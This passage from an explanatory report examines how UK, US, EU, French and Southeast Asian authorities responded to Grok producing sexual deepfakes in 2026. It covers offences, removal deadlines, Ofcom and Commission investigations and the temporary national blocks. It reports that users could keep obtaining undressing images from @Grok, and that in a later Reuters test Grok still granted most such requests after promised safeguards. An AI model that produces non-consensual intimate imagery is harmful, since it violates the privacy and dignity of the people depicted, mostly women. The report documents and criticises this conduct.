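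In the UK, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on the new offences. The title suggests that the law is about tools made for this purpose. A parallel British offence on child abuse image generators covers software "made or adapted" to produce such images. If the intimate-image offences follow that pattern, they would cover nudify apps and general models retrained to undress people. They probably would not cover an unmodified general-purpose editor with poor safeguards, which the UK would have to deal with through its rules for platforms.

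Minnesota has had a law against nudification technology since 1 August 2026, and xAI has challenged it on constitutional grounds. American courts treat most pictures as speech, so a state that restricts them because of what they show needs a strong reason and a narrowly written law. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld a state law against sharing real private sexual images without consent, finding that it met this standard.

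That precedent helps the state defend its reason for the law, since a convincing fake invades privacy in much the same way, but it is less useful for showing that the law is narrow enough. The 2020 case concerned a person who had spread a particular image, whereas a law about technology also affects people who would have used the tool lawfully. A state can more easily defend such a law when it covers an app that only undresses people than when it covers an editor with many other uses.

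### The platform

Platforms have to remove such pictures once someone reports them, but only some laws set a deadline. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules and criticizes the EU for not setting one.

| Law | Deadline for removal | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours after a valid request | $53,088 per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | 48 hours | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
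| EU Digital Services Act | None fixed | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

A removal deadline helps a victim who has found the picture and knows where to report it. It was poorly suited to the January surge, when a user could ask @Grok for another picture minutes after X removed the first. The American duty also applies mainly to services whose purpose is to share content among users, so it may not cover Grok's separate app when the pictures stay private.

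The British and European laws go further and require large platforms to reduce risks in advance. In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January. It can impose the fine in the table, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom (2026) still described the case as an investigation. The way Parliament wrote the law limits Ofcom's reach. Ofcom explained in February that it could examine X, where users see one another's posts, but could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. That service had the most explicit known material.

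The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services create for society, and to reduce them. Vergnolle found that X had published three reports on these assessments, none of which mentioned Grok. One of them classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

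Vergnolle argues that X had to assess every version of Grok, even if Grok belongs to a different company, because each version is either part of X's service or a system related to it. This argument is convincing for the @Grok account, the chatbot inside X, and an edit button that sent X's users to Grok's website. If a platform could keep an integrated product out of its yearly assessments by giving it to a sister company, the assessments would miss the features most likely to cause new problems.

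The Commission is normally slow in cases of this kind. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached only provisional conclusions about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. At the same pace, the Commission would reach provisional findings on Grok in the second half of 2028.

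Vergnolle regards the case as a test of whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the law it had. This is a fair question, as the Digital Services Act already applied to X in January. But the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, so it doesn't cover a small nudify site in the same way. Most deepfake pornography is on small sites, often based offshore. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The sites actively hosted manipulated images of eight members, all women.

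French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into X's algorithms and later expanded it to cover sexual deepfakes. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said this would not prevent them from continuing.

### Countries that blocked Grok

Three governments blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation: Indonesia on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines cited its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

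All three blocks ended within about three weeks. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools that worried the authorities. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had announced new safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X gave it written commitments to prevent misuse.

A block gives a government quick leverage because the company loses users from the first day. It only partly protects people in that country, since someone outside Indonesia, for example, can still edit a photograph of an Indonesian woman. The governments could also do little to check what they had obtained from the company. In the second round of the Reuters test, days after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok, it still granted most of the requests.
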